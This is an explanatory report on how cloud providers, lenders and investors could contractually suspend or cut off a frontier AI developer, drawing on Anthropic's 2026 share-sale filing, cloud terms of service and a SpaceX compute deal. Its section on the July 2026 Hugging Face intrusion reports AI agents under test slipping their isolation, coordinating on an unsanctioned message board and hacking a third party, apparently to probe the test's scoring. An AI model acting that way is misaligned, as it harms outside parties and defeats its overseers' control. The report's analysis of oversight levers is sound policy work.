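# Contractual Powers of Cloud Providers, Investors and Lenders to Stop a Frontier AI Developer's Deployments

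## Who can stop a frontier developer, and by what kind of right

A frontier developer is a company that trains and offers the most capable general-purpose AI models. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, are the best-known examples. Both depend heavily on other firms. They rent computing power from cloud providers, raise money from investors and banks, and sell some of their output through other companies' online stores. A contract governs each of these relationships, and many of the contracts give the other side (the counterparty) some power to interrupt or end the arrangement.

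A counterparty that uses a contractual power against a developer may also interrupt a deployment. Deployment here means making a model available to the public, to selected customers or to the developer's own staff. Because the power is private, its holder needs no statute or court order to begin using it, and usually owes the public no duty to do so. The holder may choose not to use the power, or may threaten to use it in order to get a better price.

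Much of the public evidence about these contracts comes from Anthropic's sale of shares in November 2026. A company that offers shares to the American public must file a registration statement, the Form S-1, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), describing the agreements and risks that matter to a buyer. Reuters reported on a confidential draft in September. Anthropic published the first version on 26 October and revised it several times; Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) is dated 17 November. The figures below come from press accounts of the filing and are dated where changes between versions matter. The filing is also the company's own summary of its contracts, written for investors, and may leave out the clauses that would matter most in a shutdown.

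### From training to the screen

Anthropic trains a Claude model by running a very large calculation across many thousands of chips, which produces a file of numbers called the model's weights. To answer a user, Anthropic loads a copy of the weights onto chips and runs the model there. Both stages need computing power ("compute"), so compute suppliers are involved in training the model and again in deploying it. Anthropic's largest cloud suppliers are Amazon, Google and Microsoft. It also buys capacity from the smaller cloud firms Nscale and Lambda and from SpaceX's AI subsidiary, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026).

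Anthropic gets some of its chips through a lessor instead. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026) describes an arrangement in which a company set up for the purpose borrows money, buys chips and rents them to Anthropic, while the chipmaker Broadcom backs the debt. The first such deal raised $35 billion. Bank of America, Citi, Morgan Stanley and the investment firm Blackstone are financing a second, worth $63 billion, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4B in data center commitments* (2026), which summarizes reporting by Fortune. Anthropic is not the borrower in these deals, but its supply depends on the borrower's lenders. The Business Times' *Anthropic prices blockbuster IPO at US$83 a share* (2026) quotes the company's warning to investors that if a supplier can no longer get financing, "contracted capacity may be delayed, repriced, reduced, or not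 delivered."

Other lenders deal with Anthropic directly. Hindustan Times lists a $15 billion credit line from banks led by Morgan Stanley, and $6.2 billion owed to Amazon in convertible notes, which are loans the holder can swap for shares. Anthropic can borrow up to $77 billion more through such notes from Amazon, Broadcom and Google.

Investors make some of their funding conditional. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO* reports that Amazon has agreed to provide up to $15 billion in instalments of $5 billion, each tied to Anthropic reaching a stated level of computing capacity.

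The model then reaches customers by several routes. A business can buy Claude through its existing account with Amazon, Google or Microsoft. The cloud company bills the customer, keeps a fee and passes the rest to Anthropic. Phone users will probably get the app from Apple's or Google's app store. The store's owner can remove the app, which blocks new downloads and updates, though copies already on phones will often keep working and the website stays open. Anthropic also sells directly through its own site and its API (the connection that lets a customer's software call the model), but it still needs the chips to serve those customers.

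### How a contractual right is built

A contractual right to stop something usually has four parts: a trigger, notice, a cure period and a remedy. Suppose a cloud provider believes that a developer has broken its acceptable-use policy, the provider's rules on what customers may do with the service. The breach is the trigger, the fact or finding that must exist before the provider may act. The provider sends written notice that identifies the breach. The developer then has a cure period, often some days or weeks, to fix it. If the developer fails to do so, the provider may apply the remedy named in the contract, which may be switching off the account.

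How open a trigger is to dispute depends on its wording. A missed payment is easy to prove, but a clause that lets the provider act when it "reasonably believes" that a customer poses a security risk leaves more to the provider's judgement and more room for argument afterwards. An emergency right to suspend may have no cure period, and a right to end the contract on notice needs no trigger.

One phrase from Anthropic's draft prospectus illustrates most of these elements. CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout* (2026), which carries Reuters' account of the draft, quotes Anthropic as telling investors that its Microsoft commitment "is non-cancelable except in the event of Microsoft's uncured material breach." Anthropic may therefore leave only if Microsoft commits a material breach, meaning one serious enough to damage the bargain as a whole, and does not fix it after having the chance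 to do so.

But that covers only Anthropic's right to exit, so outsiders can't tell from it when Microsoft could exit. Tom's Hardware likewise lists when Anthropic can leave its Google and Amazon deals, but not when those suppliers can cut Anthropic off. "Non-cancelable" therefore doesn't necessarily mean that supply is guaranteed. Press accounts describe both sides' exit rights for a few agreements. CNA reports that neither party can cancel the Broadcom leases except on a default. Either Lambda or Anthropic can end $34.9 billion of their roughly $41.3 billion deal if Lambda does not secure the lease on a facility in time. Either party can end the SpaceX agreements on notice after an initial period.

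A holder with a valid trigger can still choose not to act on it, which lawyers call a waiver, and may ask for new terms in return. A holder that acts without a valid trigger breaches the contract and may owe damages or face a court order to restore the service. With billions of dollars in dispute, that risk is a good reason to hesitate when the facts are unclear.

### The main rights compared

The speeds in this table reflect ordinary commercial practice. Each contract sets its own periods.

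| Right | What it stops directly | How fast |
|---|---|---|
| Suspension | One service, such as a cloud account or a marketplace listing, for a time; the contract stays in force | Within hours if the contract allows action without notice, otherwise after the notice period |
| Termination for cause | All service under one contract, permanently, because the other side broke it | After notice and a failed cure period, often several weeks |
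| Termination for convenience | All service under one contract, with no reason required | At the end of the notice period: 90 days in the SpaceX agreements |
| Consent | A named future step, such as a merger or new borrowing | At once for that step; a model already on sale stays on sale |
| Acceleration | No service; the lender demands the whole debt at once | The demand can follow a default within days; service suffers only if the developer cannot pay or refinance |
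| Refusal of further money | The next instalment, and the capacity it would have bought | On the next funding date; customers may notice nothing for months |

Suspension works fastest, but it affects only one service. Acceleration, which makes the loan due immediately, could in principle bring down the whole company, but a developer with enough cash can repay the debt and keep operating. Acceleration also requires an event of default, which is an event listed in the loan agreement, such as a missed payment, that allows the lender to use its remedies.

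A chip lessor is in the deal for a financial return, but after a default it could normally take back the hardware, which would remove machines from service. It might not want to if the chips would be hard to lease again. UA.News cites an analyst at the ratings agency KBRA who considers Google's specialised chips, called TPUs, harder to lease again than Nvidia's because fewer customers can use them.

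Funding a developer does not automatically bring a right to forbid anything it does. NDTV Profit reports that Amazon's shares in Anthropic carry no vote and that Amazon has neither a board seat nor a board observer. Lenders can be better placed than shareholders. The Business Times' opinion column *Anthropic IPO* (2026) points out that a lender negotiates triggers, reporting duties and vetoes despite owning no shares, while a buyer of ordinary shares gets a list of risk factors.

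### Public orders and voluntary pauses

A regulator's order rests on law, so it binds a developer that never agreed to it, and if the statute is broad enough it can cover every supplier and sales channel at once. A contractual right binds only the parties who signed the contract. This difference affects what the parties argue about in court. When the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk in early 2026, the company sued over whether the government's action was lawful. In a dispute with a cloud provider, the court would mostly consider what the two companies had agreed to.

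A developer can decide to pause without any trigger, notice or cure period. Its decision can also reach further than anything in the table, because the developer controls the weights and can stop its staff as well as its customers from using a model. The difficulty is whether it is willing to. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, publicly called in September 2026 for the industry to slow the pace at which it improves its models. After a close reading of the prospectus, the blogger thezvi concluded that Anthropic will admit outside evaluators unilaterally but will not slow down unless the rest of the industry does too. Anthropic would also still owe much of its compute bill during a pause, since it must make minimum payments to the big cloud providers whether or not it uses their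 machines.

### Anthropic's dependence in figures

In 2025 Anthropic made 47% of its sales, about $2.16 billion, through Amazon and Google. Business Standard's *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026), a Reuters story, adds that Anthropic paid the two platforms roughly $351 million in fees, or about 16 cents per dollar of those sales. Sales through Amazon, Google and Microsoft made up 48% of revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* (2026). Revenue in that half-year was about 14 times what it had been a year earlier, so the dollar value of sales through the three companies rose greatly even though their share was steady.

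Anthropic's obligations in the other direction are much larger. The September draft put planned infrastructure spending with six partners at at least $518 billion over a decade. By 2 November Anthropic was disclosing $895.4 billion in total commitments. Observer reports that the amendment of 10 November raised the figure to $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, substantially all for compute and infrastructure, with $70.7 billion due in the year to 30 September 2027 and much of the rest extending to 2045.

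The $900.9 billion that Anthropic must pay only partly measures its suppliers' power over it, because the figure does not show when a supplier may stop supplying it. A supplier that cut Anthropic off would put its own share of that income at risk. Broadcom could also lose money on its guarantee of the $63 billion leasing deal, which UA.News reports could cost it up to about $43 billion if Anthropic failed to pay. Anthropic is not short of cash in the near term. On 30 September it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, about twice what falls due in the following year.

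The cloud providers' overlapping roles probably matter more than the total. Google sells Anthropic compute under a minimum commitment of $114.5 billion through 2033, has invested about $23 billion and promised up to $20 billion more, resells Claude to its own cloud customers, and competes with it through its Gemini models. Amazon's minimum is $110 billion through 2036, and it also sells Claude alongside its own AI models. Hindustan Times puts Amazon's investment so far at about $18 billion, while NDTV Profit puts it at $13 billion. Microsoft is owed at least $44.9 billion through 2033 and fills the same four roles. Anthropic described the cloud providers to prospective shareholders as "investors, customers, distribution partners and competitors", and warned that they can see its pricing and might favour their own models. A firm that uses a right to suspend Anthropic may therefore gain as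 a rival but lose as a shareholder and a seller of compute, and an outsider who sees only the suspension would find it hard to tell which interest had prevailed.

### A channel, a data center and a model

None of these firms can switch off Claude everywhere by ending its own contract. If Amazon removed Claude from its marketplace, customers who buy it there would lose access, but they could switch to Anthropic, Google or Microsoft. Anthropic's staff would keep using the model internally. An app-store ban would barely affect business customers.

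Losing a data center does more damage, because training, research and serving customers all share its machines. Even so, the deployed model may stay in service. Anthropic runs its work on Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs, and processors from Nvidia and AMD. Tom's Hardware estimates that serving customers took at most 27% of the company's compute spending in the first half of 2026, while at least $5.93 billion of the $8.95 billion total went on training, research and internal use. At those proportions, Anthropic could lose a good part of its capacity and still serve its paying customers by reassigning machines from research, so the counterparty would delay the next model without stopping the current one.

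Anthropic told investors that moving its workloads to other providers would be "costly" and "time-consuming". Software tuned for one family of chips has to be modified to run on another. Anthropic also said customer demand regularly exceeds its compute, so it has little idle capacity to fall back on. A sudden withdrawal by Google or Amazon could well cause weeks of outages or rationing.

A developer with a copy of its model's weights can run the model wherever it finds enough suitable chips. Stopping every deployment by contract alone would require several counterparties to act at about the same time, each with a valid trigger under its own agreement. If the developer has already published the weights, its suppliers' contracts do not apply to copies that other people hold.

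## Suspension and termination for breaking the rules of use

A cloud provider that wants to cut off a developer will probably look first at its own rules of use. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud all publish standard contracts that forbid certain uses of their machines and let them cut off customers who break the rules. In an urgent case, each of the three may suspend a customer without first giving it time to fix the problem.

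These terms apply to ordinary customers. A developer that spends billions of dollars negotiates its own contract, and the public rarely sees its suspension clauses. Google Cloud's standard terms (2025) open with a notice that they do not apply to a customer who has signed an offline version. The published terms are still useful because they show what a provider asks for before negotiation, and the lawyers on a large deal may well start from them.

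### Rules written for misuse

AWS's Acceptable Use Policy (2021) has six prohibitions. A customer may not use the service for illegal or fraudulent activity, to violate other people's rights, to encourage violence, terrorism "or other serious harm", for child sexual exploitation, to break the security of any computer or network, or to send spam. Microsoft's Product Terms, which govern its online services, have a longer list that includes malware, cryptocurrency mining, scraping data from the service, and using the service "to replicate product functionality". Read literally, the last item could let Microsoft object to the ordinary business of a customer like Anthropic, whose products compete with Microsoft's own AI assistants, so a developer's lawyers would have good reason to ask Microsoft to remove it.

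A developer can obey all of these rules and still release a dangerous model. Suppose outside testers find that a new model could help a novice make a biological weapon, and the developer decides to sell it anyway. If no law forbids the sale and nobody has yet misused the model, it is hard to identify a rule the developer has broken.

AWS could then turn to its main contract, the Customer Agreement. The June 2026 version lets AWS suspend a customer if it reasonably determines that the customer's use of the service "poses a security risk to the Services or any third party", or that it "could subject" AWS or anyone else to liability (AWS, 2026). Liability need only be possible, and it's easy to imagine victims suing. The developer would reply that a "security risk" in a contract for computing means a risk to computers, and that a speculative lawsuit can't justify suspending a customer. The wording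 doesn't settle the argument.

Google's power to suspend a customer immediately is narrower. It may do so to protect its own services, its infrastructure or its other customers, or to comply with the law. These grounds do not include protecting third parties whom a customer's model might harm. Google does forbid customers to use its service for "High-Risk Activities", so whether it could act in the weapons example would depend largely on how the contract defines that phrase. Microsoft's warning about high-risk use instead concerns the risk that a failure of the cloud service could kill someone.

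All three companies also have rules or checks specifically for AI, but these mainly concern customers who buy AI services from them. In its Service Terms, AWS (2026) requires customers who use its AI services, including other companies' models, to follow its Responsible AI Policy. Microsoft has a code of conduct for users of its AI services and may limit a customer's access if it has a reasonable basis to believe that the customer has broken it. Google uses automated tools to detect abuse of its generative AI services and may log a customer's prompts for review if the tools flag suspicious activity. For example, a bank that uses Claude through AWS has to follow AWS's AI policy, but Anthropic probably does not have to when it only rents AWS's chips to train the next Claude.

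### Answering for users

A developer's customers can also put it in breach. AWS holds each of its customers responsible for their end users, and may suspend service when any end user is "in material breach". If a criminal uses a chatbot running on AWS to write fraudulent emails, AWS could argue that it has grounds to suspend service to the company that owns the chatbot.

Applied strictly, that rule would put every large AI company constantly in breach, since a few of its millions of users will always misuse the product. But under the Acceptable Use Policy, when AWS decides whether a violation has occurred, it may consider the customer's "ability and willingness to comply", including its processes for preventing and removing prohibited activity. A developer with working filters and a record of banning abusers would therefore have a reasonable argument that it had not violated the policy. A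 developer that learned of an abuser and did nothing would have a weaker argument, because AWS requires customers to suspend offending end users immediately.

Google sets a somewhat softer standard. Its customers must use "commercially reasonable efforts" to prevent and stop unauthorised use, though they must also ensure that their end users comply with the agreement. Google also requires businesses that mainly host other people's content to publish their rules, give the public a way to report violations, and deal with the reports promptly. Google wrote these duties for online platforms, and they probably do not cover a company offering its own chatbot.

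### From a violation to a shutdown

The table sets out the standard terms. For Microsoft, it combines the Product Terms with the older Microsoft Online Subscription Agreement of March 2019, which covers suspension and termination in more detail.

| | AWS | Google Cloud | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main triggers | Security risk, possible harm to systems, possible liability, possible fraud, material breach, non-payment, insolvency | Use-policy violation, urgent protection of the service, suspected intrusion, legal need, breach of listed restrictions, late payment | Use-policy violation or other breach, risk of unauthorized access to customer data, non-payment |
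| Notice of suspension | Required, but suspension can follow immediately | A request to correct a use-policy violation; no advance notice on urgent grounds | Reasonable notice, unless Microsoft believes it must act immediately |
| Time to fix the problem first | None in general; two business days for prohibited content | 24 hours for a use-policy violation | No fixed period for misuse; 30 days for unpaid bills |
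| Extent of suspension | Any part of the service, or all of it | Any part of the service, or all of it | The minimum necessary part |
| Termination for cause | Immediately if the problem has no remedy; otherwise if it remains 30 days after suspension | If a material breach remains 30 days after written notice; immediately if Google reasonably determines that the breach has no cure | If the problem remains 60 days after suspension, or after more than two suspensions in 12 months |

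Google's 24-hour promise may protect customers less than it appears to. Google can suspend a customer immediately for breaching any of a separate list of restrictions, and one of these prohibits using the service in violation of the acceptable-use policy. Google could therefore respond to the same violation with a 24-hour request or an immediate suspension. The text supports this reading, but a customer would object that it makes the 24-hour promise worthless, and courts usually try to give every clause in a contract some effect.

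AWS's documents overlap in a similar way. The Customer Agreement allows immediate suspension for a material breach, while the Service Terms give the customer two business days to remove "Prohibited Content", which covers content that violates the Acceptable Use Policy. If the two documents conflict, the Service Terms prevail. A developer whose stored model counted as prohibited content could therefore claim the two days. AWS would answer that its power to suspend the account is separate from its power over content. AWS can also skip the two days if the content is illegal or threatens the service, or if a government orders or requests its removal.

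Microsoft promises the most restraint. Its subscription agreement allows it to suspend only the part of the service where suspension is needed, and only for as long as the need lasts. This could matter more than the length of any notice period to a developer that trains a model in one Azure account and serves the public from another, because Microsoft would have to explain why a problem in training required it to suspend the public service too.

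Google recently expanded its power to terminate cloud contracts. Google Cloud's change log shows no amendments to its suspension or termination clauses between October 2025 and June 2026, but on 2 September 2026 the company revised its clause on material breach. ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes to companies' terms, published the old and new wording side by side. Previously, both parties had 30 days to cure a breach. Google may now terminate immediately if it "reasonably determines" that a customer's breach "is incapable of being cured". Customers did not gain a matching right against Google.

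AWS already had a comparable power. It can also terminate immediately to comply with the law "or requests of governmental entities". An official who has no legal authority to stop a developer could in principle ask AWS to do it, and AWS would have a contractual basis for agreeing. Google can use its equivalent power only if it reasonably believes that continuing the service would break the law. Both AWS and Google can end their standard agreements without cause on 30 days' notice, so proving a breach matters mainly when the provider wants to move faster or keep money the customer has promised.

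### Who judges the breach

The provider decides first whether the customer has broken the rules, and the customer then has to persuade it to reverse that decision or go to court while the service is off. Phrases such as "reasonably determines" stop a provider from acting on a whim, but they don't require it to be right. A provider that acted on credible evidence might still have been within its rights even if that evidence later turned out to be wrong.

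Even a customer that wins such an argument might recover little. Standard AWS terms exclude liability for lost profits, lost customers and the unavailability of the service, except where the law forbids it. They also cap most other liability at what the customer paid for the relevant service in the previous 12 months. Google and Microsoft also exclude lost revenue and use similar caps. A developer whose chatbot was offline for a week because of a mistaken suspension could lose a great deal of revenue and have no contractual claim to it. It might do better to ask a judge to order the service restored, an option Google's terms expressly preserve.

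The standard terms make a mistaken suspension fairly cheap for the provider, at least in damages, so a large developer has good reason to negotiate a better remedy.

A provider that ignores one breach doesn't necessarily give up its power to act on the next. Under Google's terms, Google does not waive a right by delaying its use or not using it, so a developer could not safely assume that conduct Google had tolerated for a year was now allowed.

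All three providers may suspend a customer who breaks the rules, but none promises to, and members of the public cannot make them do so. Google promises to notify the customer and request a correction when it becomes aware of a use-policy violation, but its terms give outsiders no right to enforce that promise. Someone harmed by a customer's model could send AWS an abuse report but could not make AWS act on it. Some proposals would replace the providers' discretion with a legal duty.

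Providers can change the rules. AWS may revise its Customer Agreement and policies at any time by posting a new version. Changes to Google's acceptable-use policy normally take effect 30 days after posting. Microsoft generally keeps the same terms for the length of a subscription. AWS or Google could therefore add a rule against releasing a model without outside testing, and customers on standard terms would have to accept it or leave. A developer with a negotiated contract may have the right to refuse.

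### Losing access to the weights

According to Google Cloud's *Project suspension guidelines*, suspension immediately shuts down existing workloads and cuts off users' access to the suspended resources. This could interrupt a developer's training run or take a public service offline. The developer might also lose access to files it needs to start again elsewhere, including the model's weights.

After an ordinary termination, AWS leaves the customer's content on its systems for 30 days and lets the customer retrieve it after paying all bills, but it does not promise this when it terminates for cause. Microsoft may delete a customer's data without any retention period if the customer does not fully resolve the reasons for a suspension within 60 days. Google ends access to customer data when the agreement ends, unless the contract provides otherwise.

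A developer that keeps its only copy of a model with one provider could therefore lose the model as well as access to the machines. A careful company keeps copies elsewhere, and AWS makes customers responsible for their own backups. Anthropic has several suppliers, so it should be less exposed to this risk than a smaller developer with a single cloud account.

### A commitment to pay

Anthropic called its Microsoft commitment "non-cancelable", a word that usually refers to payment obligations in cloud contracts. Google's standard terms apply nearly the same word to "the Customer's obligation to pay all Fees", but still allow Google to suspend that customer for violating the use policy.

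A single contract can contain both a spending commitment, which fixes how much the customer will pay over a period, and clauses that determine when the provider may suspend the service. The customer may have to keep paying during a suspension. AWS, for example, holds customers responsible for the fees they incur while suspended and gives them no service credits for the downtime.

A developer might promise to spend $12 billion over four years, or $250 million a month. If its provider suspends it for two months because of a breach, the developer still owes the full $12 billion unless the contract reduces the commitment. It has to fit the $500 million of missed spending into the remaining months or pay the shortfall for machines it never used.

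Leaving early would not necessarily help, because under Microsoft's subscription agreement, a customer who ends a longer Azure subscription after the first 30 days must pay for the rest of its term. A clause in Law Insider's *Termination by AWS Clause Samples*, taken from an addendum with a spending commitment, requires the customer to pay AWS a "Return Amount" if AWS terminates for cause. The clause shows that at least some large AWS customers have agreed to pay if AWS ends the contract over their breach, but it isn't evidence of what Anthropic agreed to.

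Anthropic's only stated way out of that commitment is an uncured material breach by Microsoft. A suspension that the contract permits is not a breach, so Anthropic would remain bound. A wrongful suspension that Microsoft refused to lift could be a breach and might release Anthropic from the rest of the commitment. Microsoft would therefore have to be confident that it had contractual grounds before suspending service.

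### What negotiation may have changed

A customer with this much to spend can ask for longer notice, a meeting between executives before any suspension, or a promise that the provider will suspend only the part of the service involved in the problem. It can also seek compensation for a wrongful shutdown and a guaranteed period for moving its data. It might want someone other than the provider to decide whether a breach occurred, especially when the provider sells a competing model. Customers commonly negotiate over such terms, but it is unknown which of them OpenAI or Anthropic obtained.

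Conversely, a provider worried about its reputation could have asked for stronger safety conditions than its public terms contain, such as a right to see test results before a model runs on its machines. Anthropic's public summary of its commitments might not reveal such a clause. So nobody outside these companies can say with confidence whether AWS could suspend Anthropic on the grounds it publishes for other customers.

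### Removing a model from the catalogue

When a cloud provider drops a developer's model from its catalogue, it has to consider the businesses that bought access as well as its contract with the developer. AWS promises customers at least 12 months' notice before it discontinues a material functionality they are using, and Google makes a similar promise. If one outside company's model counts as a material functionality, the provider could not withdraw it immediately.

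Both promises have exceptions broad enough to cover a serious safety problem. AWS need not wait 12 months in an emergency, when there is a risk of harm to its services or to itself, or when the law requires it to act sooner. Google may act sooner to address "a material security risk", and also to avoid a substantial economic burden, which has nothing to do with public safety. AWS can also end a customer's agreement immediately if AWS's relationship ends with a partner whose technology it uses to provide the service. If Amazon and Anthropic ended their relationship, businesses that use Claude through AWS might have little contractual protection against a sudden loss of access.

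### The Hugging Face intrusion

An incident in July 2026 shows how hard it would be for a supplier to use these powers in time. OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents (models that carry out tasks by operating software themselves) could hack when the agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026), METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, found that OpenAI had meant to isolate about 1,200 agents from one another, but that they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to understand how the test's scoring system worked.

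In this case, the rules of use clearly cover what happened. AWS forbids customers to violate the security of any computer system, and Microsoft forbids them to attempt a break-in or to disrupt other people's accounts, devices and networks. Because the break-in had already happened, a supplier would not have to argue about whether the model was dangerous in general.

OpenAI could say that it never told its agents to attack Hugging Face. That would be a weak defence under AWS's standard terms, which make a customer responsible for all activities under its account, whether or not it authorized them. The clause has an exception for activity that AWS caused by breaching the agreement, and nothing in it requires a human to have carried out the activity. Microsoft's wording is less clear. It restricts the customer and "those that access an Online Service through Customer", and a court might have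 to decide whether an AI agent belongs in either group. Microsoft could answer that OpenAI was running the agents, so OpenAI was the user.

Google may suspend service immediately to protect its own customers, but an attack on Hugging Face would meet that condition only if Hugging Face used Google Cloud. Otherwise, Google would have to ask OpenAI to correct the use policy violation within 24 hours, or invoke the overlapping restriction that may allow it to act at once. AWS, by contrast, can act on a security risk to "any third party".

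Before relying on any of these clauses, the supplier would need to know that the attack came from its machines and which customer was responsible. Hugging Face could identify the internet addresses behind an attack and send them to the supplier, which could match them to an account. Attackers who route their traffic through other people's computers make this harder. The supplier would also have to distinguish an intrusion from a security test that the target had agreed to, which it might not be able to do from network traffic alone.

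The standard terms limit how far a cloud provider may inspect its customers' activity. AWS and Google may both investigate suspected violations, but neither promises to monitor for them. AWS may ask a customer for information, but it undertakes not to access customers' content except as necessary to maintain or provide its services or to comply with the law. Google reserves a broader right to review a customer's data and applications during an investigation.

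In July, a supplier would have had almost no chance to suspend service in time. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the attack took place between 11 and 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI concluded only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, and then moved to contain them. If OpenAI needed a week to identify its own agents, a supplier with less information could easily have needed longer. A suspension on 21 July would have been too late to protect Hugging Face, though it might have prevented another attack.

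By then the supplier would also have had to explain what danger remained, although AWS could still rely on the breach itself. Microsoft promises to suspend only while the need lasts, so OpenAI could argue that the need ended when it contained the agents. A supplier that wanted to terminate the contract would face a further dispute over whether the breach could be cured. The supplier would say that a completed break-in cannot be undone, and OpenAI would say that better isolation cures the breach. Google did not give itself the power to terminate immediately for an incurable breach until September.

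The right response under these clauses would probably have been to switch off only the testing environment and leave ChatGPT running. AWS and Google could have suspended more, but no attack had come from the public service. Microsoft's promise to suspend only what is necessary also supports a narrow suspension. If the same model was also available to the public, a supplier might argue that it was unsafe there too. The supplier would then need evidence of how the model behaved outside the test, which OpenAI was far better placed to provide.

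No cloud provider appears to have announced that it suspended OpenAI over the intrusion. OpenAI itself paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). On 3 September OpenAI began releasing its next flagship model, and its announcement, *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), said the model would be available through Microsoft Azure and AWS, among other channels. Microsoft or AWS may have sent OpenAI a private warning or demanded changes first, but neither company's standard terms would have required it to tell the public.

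## Ending a contract without giving a reason: SpaceX and Anthropic

A supplier that cannot show that a developer has broken a rule may still be able to end their contract if it allows termination for convenience, which requires notice but no reason. SpaceX, which rents computing power to Anthropic, disclosed such a clause in the prospectus for its share sale: "The agreements may be terminated by either party upon 90 days' notice" (quoted in Willison, 2026).

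The clause doesn't mention a breach or a cure period. The notice would have the same legal effect whether SpaceX sent it because it thought Claude was dangerous, because it wanted the chips for its own model, Grok, or because another tenant had offered more money. If Anthropic sued, a judge would mostly consider whether SpaceX had sent the notice at the right time and in the right form.

SpaceX's motive for ending the contract can occasionally matter. American courts read a duty of good faith into most contracts, though they are generally reluctant to let it override an express right to leave for any reason. Proving only that SpaceX wanted its machines back would probably not be enough. Anthropic might have a stronger case if it could show that SpaceX had broken some other law, for example by ending the contract as part of an unlawful scheme to exclude a competitor.

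SpaceX would therefore not have to argue about whether releasing a dangerous model breaks its rules of use, or tell anyone why it was ending the contract.

### Musk's condition

SpaceX became a direct competitor of Anthropic in February 2026, when it absorbed xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and the maker of Grok. IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* quotes a post from that month in which Musk, who runs SpaceX, accused Anthropic's AI of hating several groups of people and told the company to fix it. On 6 May Anthropic announced that it would rent all of Colossus 1, a SpaceX data center in Memphis with more than 220,000 Nvidia chips.

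Musk wrote on X that he had spent a lot of time with senior Anthropic staff the week before and had been impressed. He added that SpaceX reserved "the right to reclaim the compute" if Anthropic's AI "engages in actions that harm humanity." In *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal*, Willison (2026) presumed that Musk himself would decide what counted as harm, and thought the deal created a new supply chain risk for Anthropic.

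The official announcement did not include the "harm humanity" condition, as Roytburg (2026) pointed out the next day in *Elon Musk called Anthropic 'evil' 3 months ago*, and it is still unclear whether the contract contains it. The passage of SpaceX's prospectus that Willison reproduced contains no such condition, and press accounts of Anthropic's prospectus don't mention one. No public document is known to contain the condition, and the only evidence for it is what Musk has said.

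The contracts might settle the question, but SpaceX has not published them. In late May, the SEC's staff asked SpaceX whether it had considered filing the Anthropic agreements, which would have made at least part of their text public. SpaceX did not file them. According to *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), it based its case for not filing on the 90-day exit.

If the condition exists, it matters mainly until SpaceX can end the contract without giving a reason. After that, SpaceX can give notice without having to show that Claude has harmed humanity. Before then, a separate right to take back the machines could let SpaceX act when it would otherwise have to wait, and perhaps in less than 90 days.

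The wording of Musk's post would make a poor contract clause, though. It refers to actions that the AI "engages in", which seems to mean harm that Claude has already done, so it might not cover a model that could help someone cause a disaster but had not yet done so. Anthropic could also argue that a fraud committed with Claude's help harms its victims and not humanity. A lawyer drafting the clause would want it to list the harms that count and name a person or body to decide whether one had occurred.

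### Three years or six months

SpaceX published its prospectus on 20 May. Anthropic had agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing through May 2029, with a lower fee in the first two months. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) put the total at nearly $45 billion over three years.

About a week later Musk wrote that the deal was a 180-day lease that either side could cancel on 90 days' notice. The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease* noted that the prospectus did not mention a 180-day term. The two accounts are probably compatible. Tesla Mag's *SpaceX loue 325 000 GPU à Anthropic pour 1,25 milliard par mois*, which returned to the prospectus in the autumn, reported that neither side could give notice in the first three months. Those three months plus the 90 days' notice come to about 180 days.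 Anthropic would pay the $45 billion only if both companies stayed for the full three years. Its unavoidable payments were at most about $7.5 billion.

Musk wrote, "The short term was our request, not Anthropic's." He promised a "reasonable off-ramp" but said that if computing power became very scarce, "we might need it back at some point." About three weeks earlier he had presented himself as a guardian against harm to humanity, but the reason he gave for the short lease was that his own company might need the chips.

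The two companies then amended their agreements several times between May and October. By September the figure in Anthropic's confidential draft was $84.5 billion. In the prospectus of 26 October, it rose to as much as $120.5 billion through 2029. Anthropic would pay about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX had delivered all the capacity, which Anthropic expected in December. The prospectus also described new lock-ins, periods in which neither company may cancel, which end in January 2027 for one agreement and March 2027 for the other. After that, either company may cancel on 90 days' written notice.

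Cape Fear Advisors estimated that, under the terms SpaceX described in June, either side could have left the contract by early November 2026. SpaceX gave up that early exit in amendments that also brought it a much larger customer. A supplier whose main concern was being able to stop Claude quickly would probably not have agreed to them.

### Ninety days and $9.3 billion

Public accounts give only the month in which each lock-in ends, so the earliest dates for leaving are approximate. If each lock-in runs to the end of its month, as in the news site Infobae's calculation, and one side gives notice that day, service would stop around the end of April under the first agreement and the end of June under the second. If the lock-ins end on the first of the month, as Cape Fear Advisors assumes for its earliest dates, service would stop in early April and at the end of May.

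At full delivery, 90 days of service under both agreements costs Anthropic about $9.3 billion. Infobae reports, citing Fortune, that Anthropic spent $5.6 billion on compute in the second quarter of 2026. If SpaceX gave notice under both agreements at once, Anthropic would therefore still be entitled to more computing power, measured in dollars, than it bought from all its suppliers in that quarter.

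If SpaceX decided on 1 April 2027 that a newly released Claude model was dangerous, and gave notice under both agreements that day, Anthropic could keep running the model on SpaceX's machines until 30 June. Anthropic could use those three months to find replacement capacity, while SpaceX would continue to host a model it believed to be dangerous and collect rent for it. The notice period is much longer than the attack that OpenAI's agents made on Hugging Face in July 2026, which lasted three days.

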